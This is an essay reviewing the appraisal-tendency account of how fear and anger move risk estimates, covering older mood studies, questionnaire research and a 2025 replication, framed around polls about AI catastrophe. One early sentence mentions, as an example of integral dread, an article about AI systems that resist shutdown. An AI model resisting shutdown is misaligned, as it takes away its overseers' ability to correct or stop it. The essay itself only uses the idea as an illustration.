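# Fear, Anger and Risk Estimates: The Appraisal-Tendency Account and Judgments of AI Catastrophe

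## Emotions and risk estimates: the terms and the earlier view

*Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) proposed the appraisal-tendency framework, a psychological theory of how particular emotions affect judgments and decisions. Its best-known prediction is that fear raises people's estimates of how likely a harm is and anger lowers them, even when the emotion has nothing to do with the harm. Psychologists have tested this mostly on familiar dangers such as disease, accidents and terrorism. A newer question is whether it also holds for AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster caused by AI. This question is awkward because there is no record of past cases to check estimates against.

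Suppose a pollster asks two people how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. One is angry because they have just had a shouting match with a stranger over a parking space, and the other is frightened because they are waiting for a biopsy result. Neither the argument nor the biopsy has anything to do with AI.

Psychologists call an emotion *incidental* when a person carries it into a judgment from an unrelated source. An *integral* emotion comes from the thing being judged, like the dread a reader might feel over an article about AI systems that resist shutdown. Lerner and Keltner concentrated on incidental emotion, which makes cause and effect easier to separate. If someone is afraid of AI and also thinks catastrophe is likely, the fear may have produced the estimate or the estimate may have produced the fear. A patient's fear about a biopsy can't have come from an estimate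 of AI risk. If that fear still changes the patient's estimate, the change is a mistake whatever the true probability is, so researchers can identify the error even though nobody knows the true probability of AI catastrophe.

The driver may be having a bad afternoon, or may lose their temper most days. *State* emotion is the feeling at a given moment, and *trait* emotion is a lasting tendency to have that feeling. Lerner and Keltner, who call these momentary and dispositional emotion, expected both to shift judgments in the same direction. They saw arguments each way about which has the stronger effect and made no claim about it. A momentary emotion is probably more intense, but the person usually knows what caused it, which weakens its effect on other judgments. A disposition forms early in life and becomes a habitual way of interpreting events.

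Psychologists use *valence* to mean how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, so they have the same valence. Much of what follows concerns whether valence is the only thing about them that affects risk estimates.

The pollster wants a *risk estimate*, a judgment of how likely or how frequent a harm is. If she asked instead whether governments should halt AI development for five years, the answer would be closer to a *risk choice*, a decision between a safer and a riskier option. A person could put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent whether calm or frightened, but be willing to run that risk only when calm. So evidence that fear makes people cautious does not by itself show that fear makes them think the danger is more probable.

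### The valence view and the newspaper experiments

When Lerner and Keltner wrote, most research on feeling and judgment only compared good moods with bad ones. Researchers worked on the assumption that any unpleasant feeling makes judgments more pessimistic, so a bad mood of any kind would make all risks look larger.

Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues (1992), in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*, argued that people judge an event more likely when its emotional tone matches their mood. Happy people, for example, think good weather more likely. They reported the effect in three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 participants, which covered a range of specific emotions and tasks and included a statewide sample outside the laboratory. But the participants' moods were natural, and people in low spirits may have had worse luck than others and may be sensibly basing their estimates on that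 experience. To show that mood itself changes the estimates, an experimenter has to induce it.

In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published a set of experiments on how mood affects risk estimates, which became one of the most widely cited works on emotion and risk. Earlier researchers had asked people to estimate how many deaths various causes bring about, and had found that people overestimate deaths from spectacular causes that get press coverage and underestimate deaths from dull ones. People think homicide is much more common than suicide, for instance, when the reverse is true. The usual explanation was that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. Johnson and Tversky used the same task, but first had participants read newspaper stories designed to make them feel good or bad. Participants then estimated how many people die each year from causes such as heart attack.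 Those who had read the unpleasant stories gave higher numbers than those who had read the pleasant ones.

The reasoning behind the design is clearest in an earlier conference report of no more than two pages, *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981), which described three studies. In the basic procedure, participants believed they were helping with research on newspaper reporting. They read a graphic account of one person's death that contained almost no general information, and afterwards reported much more depression than a control group that had read no story. Participants gave their death estimates later, in a questionnaire that seemed unrelated.

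Tversky and Johnson considered several possible results. Readers might not change their estimates at all, which would be justified because the story held no information about how often people die that way. They might raise their estimate only for the cause of death in the story. They might also raise their estimates for similar causes, so that a story about leukemia would raise estimates for lung and stomach cancer but not for airplane accidents. Or they might raise their estimates for every cause of death.

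People who read stories about deaths gave estimates about 40 percent higher than the control group's for all causes of death, whatever the story's topic. In the third study, Tversky and Johnson added questions about divorce and bankruptcy, and those estimates rose too. They also tested a story with no death or danger, about a run of unhappy events in the main character's life, and it produced almost the same pattern. They concluded that any theory of emotion and risk has to explain why a bad mood alone changes estimates and why the similarity between the story and the risk doesn't affect the size of the change.

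This is evidence that incidental feelings can affect risk estimates. In a later study, *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic used a real disaster instead of an invented story. They reminded some Swedish students of the 2004 tsunami, which had not directly affected them. The reminded students felt that their lives were more finite and held fewer opportunities, and the researchers found similar effects on perceptions of risk.

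Applying the result to AI catastrophe takes an extra step, however. Johnson and Tversky asked about deaths that recur every year because, according to Lerner and Keltner, risk researchers had found that frequency estimates indicate perceived risk better than probability estimates do. An event that has never happened has no yearly count, so a pollster can only ask for its probability, and these experiments did not ask for probabilities.

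### Matching memories

A sad story about one person can make bankruptcy seem more common. One explanation is that moods change what people remember. In *Mood-congruent memory revisited*, Faul and LaBar (2023) describe mood-congruent memory as a bias of emotional memory towards content that fits a past or current mood. *Mood* here means a sustained, diffuse state rather than a brief emotional reaction to a particular event.

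Gordon Bower's classic 1981 theory of the process treats an emotion as a unit in a network of memories, linked to events that took place while the person felt it. Feeling the emotion again activates the unit, which makes the linked events easier to retrieve. For example, when someone in low spirits judges how common house fires are, accidents and bad news come to mind more readily than usual, and the person takes this as a sign that such things happen often. This was the main explanation for the effect of mood on judgment, according to a literature review in *All Negative Moods are Not equal*.

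The network theory has had mixed support. If emotions become linked to whatever happens at the time, people should remember anything they learned in a sad mood better when they are sad again, even a list of neutral words. An early experiment by Bower and two colleagues found this effect. *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval* describes a second attempt, in which participants learned one list while happy and another while sad, and later recalled both in one mood or the other. They remembered about the same share of each list, and the researchers judged the effect unreliable in the laboratory. That result counts against one part of the network theory, but it leaves open whether sad people favour memories with sad *content*, which is the part the explanation of risk estimates depends on.

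The newspaper experiments fit the memory account slightly awkwardly. One would expect a leukemia story to bring cancer to mind more than airplane accidents, and so to raise the cancer estimates more. A defender of the account can fairly reply that the effect comes from the reader's mood rather than the story's topic, and that a bad mood is linked to bad memories of every kind. But this reply makes the account hard to distinguish from its main rival.

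### Feelings as information

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed the rival account, the affect-as-information model (*affect* is the general term for moods and emotions). In *Mood as Information* (2003), they recall that the memory theory did not seem quite right to them, because in their experience things simply felt better on good days, without much recollection of happy events.

On their model, people take a shortcut when they face a difficult question, and consult their feelings. A person asked how satisfied she is with her life asks herself how she feels about it, usually without noticing, instead of adding up how her job, health and friendships are going. But she consults whatever she is feeling at the time, so she may mistake an unrelated mood for a response to the question. Schwarz and Clore stress that she need not consciously attribute the mood to her life. People treat whatever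 is in their minds while they think about something as relevant to it, unless they have reason to doubt that it is. The patient in the pollster's survey would be thinking about AI while feeling uneasy, and would take the unease as a response to AI.

The two accounts make different predictions when a person has another explanation for the mood. In the first experiment of their 1983 article, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, Schwarz and Clore asked 61 students to describe a happy or a sad event from their lives in vivid detail, and then to rate their lives as a whole. Writing about a sad event should bring sad material to mind, so the memory account predicts lower ratings whatever students think caused their mood. Yet the sad memories had little effect on students who had reason to blame their low mood on the room. Later results on likelihood estimates, in *Beyond Valence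 in the Perception of Likelihood*, also supported feelings as information over memory.

Their second experiment is famous, but its result has not held up well. Interviewers telephoned students on sunny or rainy days, and the students reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, provided the interviewer had not mentioned the weather. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, compared this result with much larger surveys. The effect was almost zero in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, and there was none in an American survey with a million respondents, even on days with unseasonable weather. He also pointed out that the original difference, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. Schwarz objected that the 1983 experiment was about people misreading their moods,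 which the large surveys did not measure. Simonsohn says that the failure to find the effect does not show the theory to be wrong. That seems right, because if the weather barely changes people's moods, comparing sunny and rainy days is a poor way to study the effects of mood.

There are other signs that the effect of mood has limits. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments in which researchers successfully put people in good or bad moods and found that their answers about work, health and personality hardly changed. The researchers could not rule out that this holds only for neutrally worded questions, and a question about catastrophe is not neutrally worded. Mood can even have the opposite of its usual effect. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review, describes a study in which sitting in an unpleasant room rather than a pleasant one lowered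 people's satisfaction with life in general but raised their satisfaction with their own housing, presumably because their dormitories seemed better by comparison.

Schwarz and Clore themselves supply the most important qualification to the examples of the driver and the patient. People easily misread a mood because it has no obvious source, but they usually know the source of an emotion such as anger. The driver knows that the anger is about the parking space, and should therefore be less likely to take it for a reaction to AI. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into a general irritation and the person no longer connects it with its cause.

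### Can two unpleasant emotions have opposite effects?

The newspaper stories left their readers depressed, which is not the same as afraid or angry. An experiment that compares a bad mood with a good one, or with no induced mood, cannot show whether two bad moods affect estimates differently. If a story frightened most readers and angered a few, and fear raised risk estimates while anger lowered them, the average estimate might still go up and hide the difference.

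According to Lerner and Keltner, supporters of the valence view had mostly not claimed that fear and anger have the same effect on judgment. They had left the matter unspecified, so the same effect became the default prediction. That default is questionable, since most people would expect a badly frightened leader to decide differently from a furious one. Fear and anger also differ in facial expression, bodily response and *appraisals*, or readings of the situation, such as how certain it is and who controls it.

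Neither mechanism depends on valence alone. Lerner and Keltner allowed that frightened and angry people might recall different memories, or might use their present sense of certainty and control as information. Schwarz and Clore came to accept that specific emotions carry information beyond whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Both mechanisms could therefore explain how feelings affect risk estimates even if not all bad feelings make risks look larger.

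On the valence view, the driver and the patient should both give the pollster a higher estimate than they would on a calm day. The newspaper experiments could not show whether the driver's anger might instead lower the estimate.

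## The theory: why fear and anger should move risk estimates in opposite directions

On Lerner and Keltner's theory, the driver's anger should lower the estimate and the patient's fear should raise it. They reached this prediction by combining research on how situations seem to people feeling a given emotion with research on why some hazards seem riskier than others.

### The six dimensions

Appraisal theories of emotion hold that what people feel depends on how they interpret their circumstances. Two people who lose the same job can feel differently because one thinks the manager cheated them and the other is wondering how to pay the rent. In 1985 the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth studied which interpretations distinguish one emotion from another. They asked people to recall times when they had felt particular emotions, 15 in all, and to rate how each situation had seemed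 to them. The ratings fell along six independent dimensions.

Lerner and Keltner took over these dimensions and gave the position of anger and fear on each, relative to other emotions:

| Dimension | What a high position means | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Events seem predictable and comprehensible | High | Low |
| Pleasantness | The person feels pleasure | Low | Low |
| Attentional activity | Something draws the person's attention instead of repelling it | Medium | Medium |
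| Anticipated effort | The situation seems to call for physical or mental exertion | Medium | High |
| Control | Individuals, not circumstances, seem to bring events about | High | Low |
| Responsibility | Someone or something other than oneself seems responsible | High | Medium |

Fear and anger differ greatly in certainty and control. Both are unpleasant, and they don't differ in attention. The angry driver knows exactly what happened in the car park and that a person did it. The frightened patient doesn't know what the laboratory will find, and nobody controls whether the lump is malignant.

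### From an emotion to a risk estimate

The table describes the situations that go with each emotion. Lerner and Keltner's theory applies to a pollster's question about AI only if the appraisals outlast those situations. They draw on functional theories, which hold that emotions exist to help people deal quickly with problems and opportunities. An emotion interrupts what the person was thinking about and directs attention, memory and judgment towards the problem. Lerner and Keltner argue that this focus can be strong enough to spread to unrelated events. They call the result an *appraisal tendency*, a disposition to interpret new situations using the central appraisals of an emotion the person already feels. An angry person should tend to see the next bad event as predictable and somebody's doing, while a frightened person should tend to see it as unpredictable and beyond anyone's control.

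How large a leap this is depends on what appraisals are. Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, report that many theorists regard appraisals as components of an emotion, so that being afraid partly consists in finding things uncertain. If these theorists are right, a person who is still afraid still feels uncertain, and it would not be very surprising if some of that uncertainty affected their next judgment. If appraisals only precede and cause an emotion, we need an explanation of why the emotion would produce them again. Ellsworth and Scherer doubt that experiments can settle the question, because the answer depends so much on how a researcher defines "emotion".

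The remaining step connects certainty and control with risk. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) belongs to a body of research on how people judge hazardous activities and technologies. Lerner and Keltner took from this research two factors that reliably determine how risky people think a hazard is. Hazards high on *unknown risk* seem uncertain, and hazards high on *dread risk* seem to be beyond the individual's control. Lerner and Keltner matched certainty with unknown risk and control with dread risk, which gives the following argument for fear:

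1. A frightened person tends to see new situations as uncertain and as under the control of circumstances.
2. Hazards seem riskier when they seem uncertain and uncontrollable.
3. So a frightened person will give higher risk estimates, even for hazards that have nothing to do with the fear.

By the same argument, anger should lower risk estimates, because an angry person sees certainty and individual control in new situations.

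Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Slovic's factors describe differences between *hazards*. People think hazards beyond their control are riskier than hazards within it. Lerner and Keltner need a claim about differences between *people*, that someone who feels less in control than a neighbour will give a higher estimate for the same hazard. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the one about hazards. Someone could rate nuclear accidents as riskier than bicycle accidents because nuclear accidents seem harder to control, and still give the same two ratings whether frightened or calm.

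### Happiness, hope and surprise

If certainty and control determine how an emotion affects risk estimates, its pleasantness shouldn't matter, and two pleasant emotions could have opposite effects. Happy people tend to feel sure of their situation and in control of it, so happiness should lower risk estimates, as anger does. People hope for things they might not get, so hope should raise risk estimates, as fear does.

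Both this theory and the valence view predict that happy people will give low risk estimates, so testing happiness can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for hope and surprise. On the valence view, a pleasant feeling should make dangers look smaller, but Lerner and Keltner class surprise as a pleasant emotion with low certainty and expect it to increase perceptions of risk. Later questionnaire studies tested happiness and hope.

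The case for the prediction about hope is mixed. Roseman, Spindel and Jose tested a scheme in which joy goes with a certain reward and hope with an uncertain one, as the prediction requires. But their scheme links both emotions to events caused by circumstances, so it gives no reason to think happy people see more human control than hopeful people do.

Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, found a characteristic pattern of appraisals for every emotion they analysed except hope. They reversed the 1985 procedure by giving 240 Stanford students a description of an appraisal, such as being uncertain about what was happening, asking them to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted it, and then asking what they had felt. This may not have been a fair test of the prediction about hope, because the students recalled only unpleasant experiences, and people probably feel a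 different sort of hope in bad situations than in good ones.

### Being certain is different from being safe

Certainty by itself can't explain why angry people should think dangers are small, because a person can also be certain that something terrible is about to happen. Someone who has read a good deal about AI and concluded that it will kill everyone is certain and has a very high risk estimate.

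Lerner and Keltner predict that fear raises everyone's risk estimates and anger lowers them. That prediction doesn't follow from assuming that uncertain people hedge towards 50 percent while certain people move towards 0 or 100. On that assumption, someone who would calmly put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2 percent might say 10 percent when afraid and 1 percent when angry, as Lerner and Keltner predict. But someone who would normally say 90 percent might say 75 when afraid and 97 when angry, which is the reverse of their prediction. The assumption also doesn't help with the yearly death counts they used in their own study, because a count has no midpoint to drift towards.

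The evidence that fear and anger differ in certainty is also weaker than the table's "high" and "low" suggest. In the 1985 study, anger was associated with only moderate certainty. In a later study of students before and after an exam, anger had no clear association with certainty, and Ellsworth and Smith did not find one in 1988 either. They concluded that certainty may be typical of pure anger without being essential to it.

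Ellsworth and Smith's results for fear were mixed. Across all 240 students, those who had been more uncertain had also been more afraid. But on a scale from 1 to 9, fear averaged 6.2 among the 24 students who had recalled an uncertain situation and 5.1 among the 24 who had recalled a certain one, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Groups of 24 are small, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect, but even the students who knew exactly what was going on reported a fair amount of fear.

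Ellsworth and Smith suspected that "certainty" covers several things. In their data, certainty about what is happening now was distinct from the ability to predict how it will turn out, and fear had more to do with uncertainty about the present. They suggested that the uncertainty that matters most in fear is about whether one can cope with the threat, either by escaping it or by dealing with it. This would support Lerner and Keltner's argument, because a person who doubts that they can cope has a reason to think the danger is greater. It would also make certainty very hard to distinguish from control.

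### Who is in control?

If certainty can't explain anger's predicted effect on risk estimates, control has to, but Lerner and Keltner use "control" in more than one sense. They define high control as events being brought about by individual agency, and the individual could be anyone. They describe dread risk as a lack of individual control, which most naturally means that the person facing the hazard can't do anything about it. Later they describe anger as involving *personal* control and suggest that anger could strengthen people's illusions about how much they influence events.

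The ambiguity goes back to the 1985 data. Smith and Ellsworth had expected responsibility and control to form separate dimensions, but people's ratings of the two overlapped and formed two different dimensions instead. One separates oneself from other people, and the other separates human beings in general from impersonal circumstances. Lerner and Keltner's "control" corresponds to the second. A driver who loses a parking space to a stranger therefore counts as high on control, even though the stranger, not the driver, controlled what happened.

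Ellsworth and Smith found the same pattern among students, who were angrier when they recalled situations in which someone else had been responsible or in control (an average of 5.8 on the nine-point scale) than when they had been responsible or in control themselves (4.5). If anything, then, people's anger goes with others' control rather than their own.

The prediction for fear survives either reading. If nobody controls what happens, then the frightened person doesn't control it either. (The association between fear and lack of control is not very firm, though. Students who recalled events beyond anyone's control were hardly more afraid than students who recalled events that a person had controlled, at 5.7 and 5.1.)

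The prediction for anger depends on what the question is about. If the pollster asks how likely the driver is to have a car accident, anger should lower the estimate only if it makes the driver feel personally able to prevent one. Believing that other people have control should not lower it, because other drivers could cause the accident. If the pollster asks how many people will die in floods this year, the driver's personal control is irrelevant. Anger should then lower the estimate only if it makes floods seem like something people can manage and the driver trusts them to do it.

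AI catastrophe makes the problem worse, because people build AI systems and would have to prevent the catastrophe. An angry person might think that engineers and governments are in charge and can stop in time. But anger also involves seeing other people as responsible for bad events, so an angry person could just as easily conclude that the people in charge of AI are going to get everyone killed. Both thoughts fit the appraisals in the table, but they lead to opposite estimates. An angry person would arrive at the low estimate only if they felt powerful or at least trusted whoever is in control.

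There is some reason to think that anger can make people feel powerful. Ellsworth and Scherer distinguish two meanings of "control": whether anyone can control the situation, and whether the person feeling the emotion can. On their account, a person who feels strongly in control and believes that someone has broken an important social norm may feel a rather enjoyable righteous indignation, while a person who is intensely angry and losing control may feel a desperate rage. Indignation could plausibly make dangers look manageable, but it's less clear why desperate rage would. A questionnaire that only measures how angry people are would not distinguish the two.

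One of Ellsworth and Smith's results fits the idea of power. They asked one group of students to recall something unfair that had happened to them. These students reported the most anger of the six groups in that part of the study, at 6.5, and by far the least fear, at 3.2, even though they rated their situations as the least predictable. To explain this, Ellsworth and Smith cite Ira Roseman's proposal that people who think they didn't deserve a harm gain a sense of moral strength, which makes them less likely to be afraid. That could be a better argument for the anger prediction than Lerner and Keltner's own, since a person can feel morally strong without feeling certain or in control. But we would still need a reason to think that feeling strong makes people expect floods or AI systems to kill fewer people.

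People rarely feel one emotion at a time. Only 15 of the 240 students reported a single emotion, and the average student reported nearly four. Ellsworth and Smith expected anger and fear to blend when someone blames another person for a situation and is unsure about some part of it. Many people who worry about AI companies must be in that position. Lerner and Keltner predict opposite effects for the two emotions but give no rule for combining them.

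### When the effect should stop

Lerner and Keltner expected appraisal tendencies to stop operating under two conditions. The *goal-attainment hypothesis* is that an emotion stops affecting other judgments once the person has dealt with the problem that caused it, even if the feeling persists. If the stranger apologises and gives up the parking space, the driver may stay angry for another ten minutes, but the anger should no longer affect an estimate of AI risk. If the biopsy result is good, the patient's estimate should be back to normal even if their hands are still shaking when the pollster calls.

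Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts that an emotion stops affecting judgment once the problem that provoked it is resolved, even if the feeling remains. Under the feelings-as-information model, people simply consult what they feel, so the effect should last as long as the feeling does. A researcher could test the two accounts by resolving the problem while leaving the feeling in place. Early evidence from a study of anger at an unpunished crime favoured Lerner and Keltner's theory.

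The *cognitive-awareness hypothesis* is that the effect stops when people monitor how they are making a judgment. They then concentrate on relevant information and discount irrelevant feelings. Telling people that they will have to justify their answers to somebody can prompt this monitoring. Schwarz and Clore's model leads to a similar expectation, but on their account a person only needs to see that the feeling came from somewhere else. The patient already knows where the fear came from. On Lerner and Keltner's hypothesis, knowing this may not help unless the patient also asks whether the fear is affecting the answer.

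### Other explanations of the same pattern

If frightened people gave higher risk estimates and angry people gave lower ones, the pattern would fit Lerner and Keltner's theory, but certainty and control might have nothing to do with it. Lerner and Keltner acknowledged that their first study could not test mechanisms.

The obvious alternative explanation is that emotions prepare people to act. Ellsworth and Smith describe anger as the emotion of "fight", which prepares a person to attack and remove an obstacle, and fear as the emotion of "flight". It would make sense for someone about to attack to be optimistic about their chances, and for someone about to run to err on the side of seeing danger. That explains, without reference to certainty or to who is in control, why anger and fear might have opposite effects.

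The two explanations predict different effects of hope. A hopeful person is moving towards something, so an account based on readiness to approach or avoid would group hope with anger and predict lower risk estimates, whereas Lerner and Keltner's account groups hope with fear and so predicts higher ones. If emotions work through appraisals, they should also change how large a danger seems before people decide what to do about it, but if they work by preparing action, they could change people's risk choices without changing their risk estimates.

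Readiness to act is a loose idea, however, that can support quite different predictions. In *Incidentally elicited multiple, discrete emotions have differential effects on risky behavior* (2023), Matsumoto and Wilson proposed an "action priming" account to complement the appraisal-tendency framework. They predicted that fear and sadness would make people take *more* risks, although one would expect people who are ready to flee to be cautious. Their reasoning was that people who feel threatened, or feel that they have lost something, may gamble to recover or may feel that they have little left to lose.

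In one experiment, students viewed sets of photographs meant to induce emotions and then inflated a balloon on a screen. Each click earned points but brought the balloon closer to an unknown bursting point, at which the student lost the points for that round. As predicted, the frightened and sad students, grouped together, took the most risks, more than the angry and disgusted students grouped together. The effect disappeared when the task was less uncertain.

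This result does not refute Lerner and Keltner. Matsumoto and Wilson measured risk choices, not risk estimates, and a student who clicks again may still think the balloon is quite likely to burst. They also pooled fear with sadness for the main comparison and did not register their analyses in advance.

In 2007 Han, Lerner and Keltner revised the framework for research on consumers. They stated explicitly what the original article had only implied, that an emotion should affect a judgment only when its central appraisals bear on that judgment. This keeps the theory from predicting that every emotion affects every judgment. It also makes the theory depend more on the match between appraisals and risk, which is where the problem with certainty and control arises.

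In 2015 Lerner and several colleagues placed the framework inside a larger "emotion-imbued choice" model. As Matsumoto and Wilson describe it, this model includes incidental emotions like the driver's, but also the emotions people expect to feel about the outcome of a decision and the frustration of having to make it. The larger model better fits most real opinions about AI, which people form while feeling something about AI itself. But it relies on the appraisal-tendency framework to predict which way a particular emotion should push a judgment, so the prediction about anger still depends on whose control the angry person has in mind.

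## Questionnaire studies of fearful and angry people, and their 2025 replication

The simplest test of the prediction is to find people who are often afraid or often angry and ask them about risks. Lerner and Keltner did this in the same article that set out the theory. They gave 97 students at the University of California several packets of questionnaires. To keep the students from connecting the questions about their temper with the questions about death, they told them that different researchers had pooled short, unrelated studies to fill the hour.

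The first packet measured trait emotion. For fear, students rated how much things such as snakes and enclosed places frightened them, and how often they felt nervous or anxious. For anger, one scale measured sudden, intense anger and another measured milder, chronic kinds, such as finding other drivers infuriating. The next packet contained Johnson and Tversky's questionnaire, in which students estimated yearly deaths from 12 causes, including strokes, floods and brain cancer. The only figure they had for reference was 50,000 American deaths a year in car accidents.

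More fearful students also tended to be angrier. The correlation between the two traits was .48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Lerner and Keltner therefore put both traits into one regression, which shows how each trait relates to the death estimates among people with the same level of the other. Fear was associated with higher estimates (t = 2.39) and anger with lower ones (t = −2.00). The t value measures the size of an association relative to its uncertainty. In a sample this small, it has to be beyond about ±1.99 to pass the usual 5 percent test, so the result for anger only just passed.

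Each trait's association with the death estimates is clear only when the regression holds the other trait constant. The simple correlations, worked out from the published figures, were about +.16 for fear and −.10 for anger, and neither would have been distinguishable from zero among 97 people. Together, the two traits account for about 7 percent of the variation in the estimates.

Lerner and Keltner also measured how the students felt at the start of the session. Students with high trait fear were much more afraid at that moment than students with low trait fear. The difference in current anger between students with high and low trait anger was small and not statistically reliable (p = .09), so the bad-tempered students were probably not very angry while they estimated deaths from floods. This is consistent with the theory, which treats a disposition as a habit of interpretation, but the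 study provides little evidence about how momentary anger affects risk estimates.

### The 2001 studies

Lerner and Keltner followed this with a longer article, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), which reported three more questionnaire studies and a fourth study that induced emotions in the laboratory.

Study 1 used the "disease problem", a test of risk choice devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Officials expect an outbreak to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same two options in terms of deaths, so 400 people die under the safe programme. People tend to prefer the safe programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Psychologists call this influence of wording the framing effect.

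Among 75 students in a classroom, the fearful ones leaned towards the safe programme and the angry ones towards the gamble, whichever version they read. The problem gives all the probabilities, so the result concerns risk choices, not risk estimates. It was also statistically fragile. Some of the p values in Studies 1 and 3 were .055 and .08, slightly over the usual cut-off of .05, and the tests were one-tailed, according to a footnote. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach.

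In Study 2, which was much larger, 601 students filled in questionnaires at home. They rated how likely each of 26 good and bad events was to happen to them compared with their peers, a measure of *comparative optimism*. Angry students and happy students were optimistic, and fearful students were pessimistic. According to the article, the pattern was the same for good and bad events. This was hard to reconcile with the valence view, because the angry students' risk estimates were more like those of the happy students than those of the fearful ones.

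In Study 3, Lerner and Keltner tested whether the pattern depends on the event. An emotion can change how people see an event more when its controllability is open to interpretation than when nearly everyone would agree on it. A separate group rated each event for certainty and control, and Lerner and Keltner called those with ratings in the middle *ambiguous*. They then interviewed 118 people face to face, in case angry and happy people had only been boasting on paper. The gap between angry and fearful people was much smaller for unambiguous events than for ambiguous ones.

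Study 3 included only people who scored more than one standard deviation above average on one of the three emotions but not on the other two. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average.) This separates angry people from fearful people, but it excludes everyone who is both. If the two traits follow a bell curve and correlate at about .5, roughly two in five very angry people are also very fearful, so the study's angry group was not typical of angry people.

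### The replication

By March 2022 the 2001 article had almost 5,000 citations but apparently no published direct replication. Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025) repeated Studies 1 to 3 in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. Their article appeared online in December 2025 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which had also published the original. It is a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the hypotheses and analyses in advance. According to *Replicating the relationship between emotions and judgments of risk*, none of the data existed at that stage, so the researchers couldn't choose their analysis based on the results.

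Lu and colleagues combined the three studies in one online survey of 780 American adults, whose average age was 43. They cut the list of events to 23 and adjusted some for an older sample, so that a heart attack before age 50 became a heart attack within the next ten years. Participants rated their chances on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with other workers of their own age and gender on the same survey platform. The analysis used everyone's full scores rather than dividing people into angry and fearful groups.

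Chambers (2024) recommended the finished report in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, a title that describes the results fairly. Lu and colleagues give the details in their 2024 manuscript, and the journal article's abstract reports the same sample size and pattern. With the other emotions held constant, anger was associated with optimism overall and for both good and ambiguous events. For bad events, anger was associated with pessimism, as the valence view predicts. Fear was associated with pessimism throughout.

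### What "angry people are optimistic" means

In this sample, people with more trait anger were on average slightly less optimistic, with a correlation of −.15. Anger was associated with greater optimism only when fear was held constant.

The arithmetic needs just three correlations. Anger correlates −.15 with optimism, fear correlates −.39 with optimism, and anger and fear correlate .54 with each other. The standardised weight for anger in a regression with fear is then

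(−.15 − (−.39 × .54)) / (1 − .54²) = .061 / .708 ≈ +.09.

So if two people are equally fearful and one is a standard deviation angrier, we should expect the angrier one to be about .09 standard deviations more optimistic. Statisticians call this *suppression*, because the overlap between anger and fear was hiding a positive association between anger and optimism.

Someone who is a standard deviation angrier than average scores .09 higher on optimism because of the anger. But angry people are usually fearful too, so this person is probably about .54 standard deviations more fearful than average. Each standard deviation of fear lowers optimism by .44, so the fear lowers this person's score by .24. The net score is −.15, which is mildly pessimistic.

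The result of this calculation depends on the kind of event. The first two columns of numbers below are correlations from Lu and colleagues' manuscript, and the last column follows from them. Positive numbers always mean optimism, so for bad events they mean thinking the event *less* likely.

| Events | Anger | Fear | Anger, with fear held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | −.15 | −.39 | +.09 |
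| Good events | +.06 | −.18 | +.22 |
| Bad events | −.28 | −.36 | −.12 |
| Ambiguous events | −.05 | −.33 | +.18 |
| Unambiguous events | −.19 | −.36 | +.01 |

Lu and colleagues also held happiness constant, as the original article had, which makes angry people look slightly more optimistic overall. Their coefficient for anger is 0.22. They label it as standardised, but it appears to be in raw scale points, and in standard deviations it is about .13. The association is small on either scale.

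Holding fear constant is legitimate for testing the theory, but not for describing angry people. Lerner and Keltner's claim is about the effect of anger itself, so if angry people are pessimistic only because they are also afraid, that is no evidence against it. But if a pollster knows only that a respondent has a bad temper, her best guess is that the respondent is slightly gloomier than average about their own future.

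A better objection from defenders of the valence view concerns the replication's fear measure, which combined a general anxiety scale with questions about fears, mostly of being judged by other people. Scores on it correlated −.68 with happiness, so it largely measured how bad people generally feel. Holding it constant removes much of what makes anger unpleasant, and what remains may be closer to assertiveness than to rage. The valence view doesn't imply that assertive people are pessimists. Holding happiness constant as well makes this problem worse. The correlations can't settle the matter because they don't show what the remaining part of anger feels like.

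### Good events and bad events

The replication went against the theory on bad events, and AI catastrophe is a bad event. Holding fear constant weakened anger's association with pessimism, from −.28 to −.12, but did not reverse it. The result was the same when the regression included happiness (p = .024).

Saying that angry people were optimistic "overall" is therefore a little misleading. In this survey, people's optimism about good events did not predict their optimism about bad events (r = −.01). An overall score averages the two, so it depends on how many questions of each kind the survey includes. This one had 11 good events and 12 bad ones. In raw scale points, anger's coefficient was +0.68 for the good events and −0.20 for the bad, which gives the overall figure of 0.22 when weighted by the number of questions. If fewer than about a quarter of the events had been good, the same answers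 would have made angry people look pessimistic overall.

Several of the good events involve fame or money, such as winning an award, getting into the newspaper, marrying someone wealthy or doubling one's income. At a given level of fear, angry people thought they were more likely than their peers to experience these events. This may be a kind of optimism, but it seems to reflect self-regard more than a belief that danger is unlikely.

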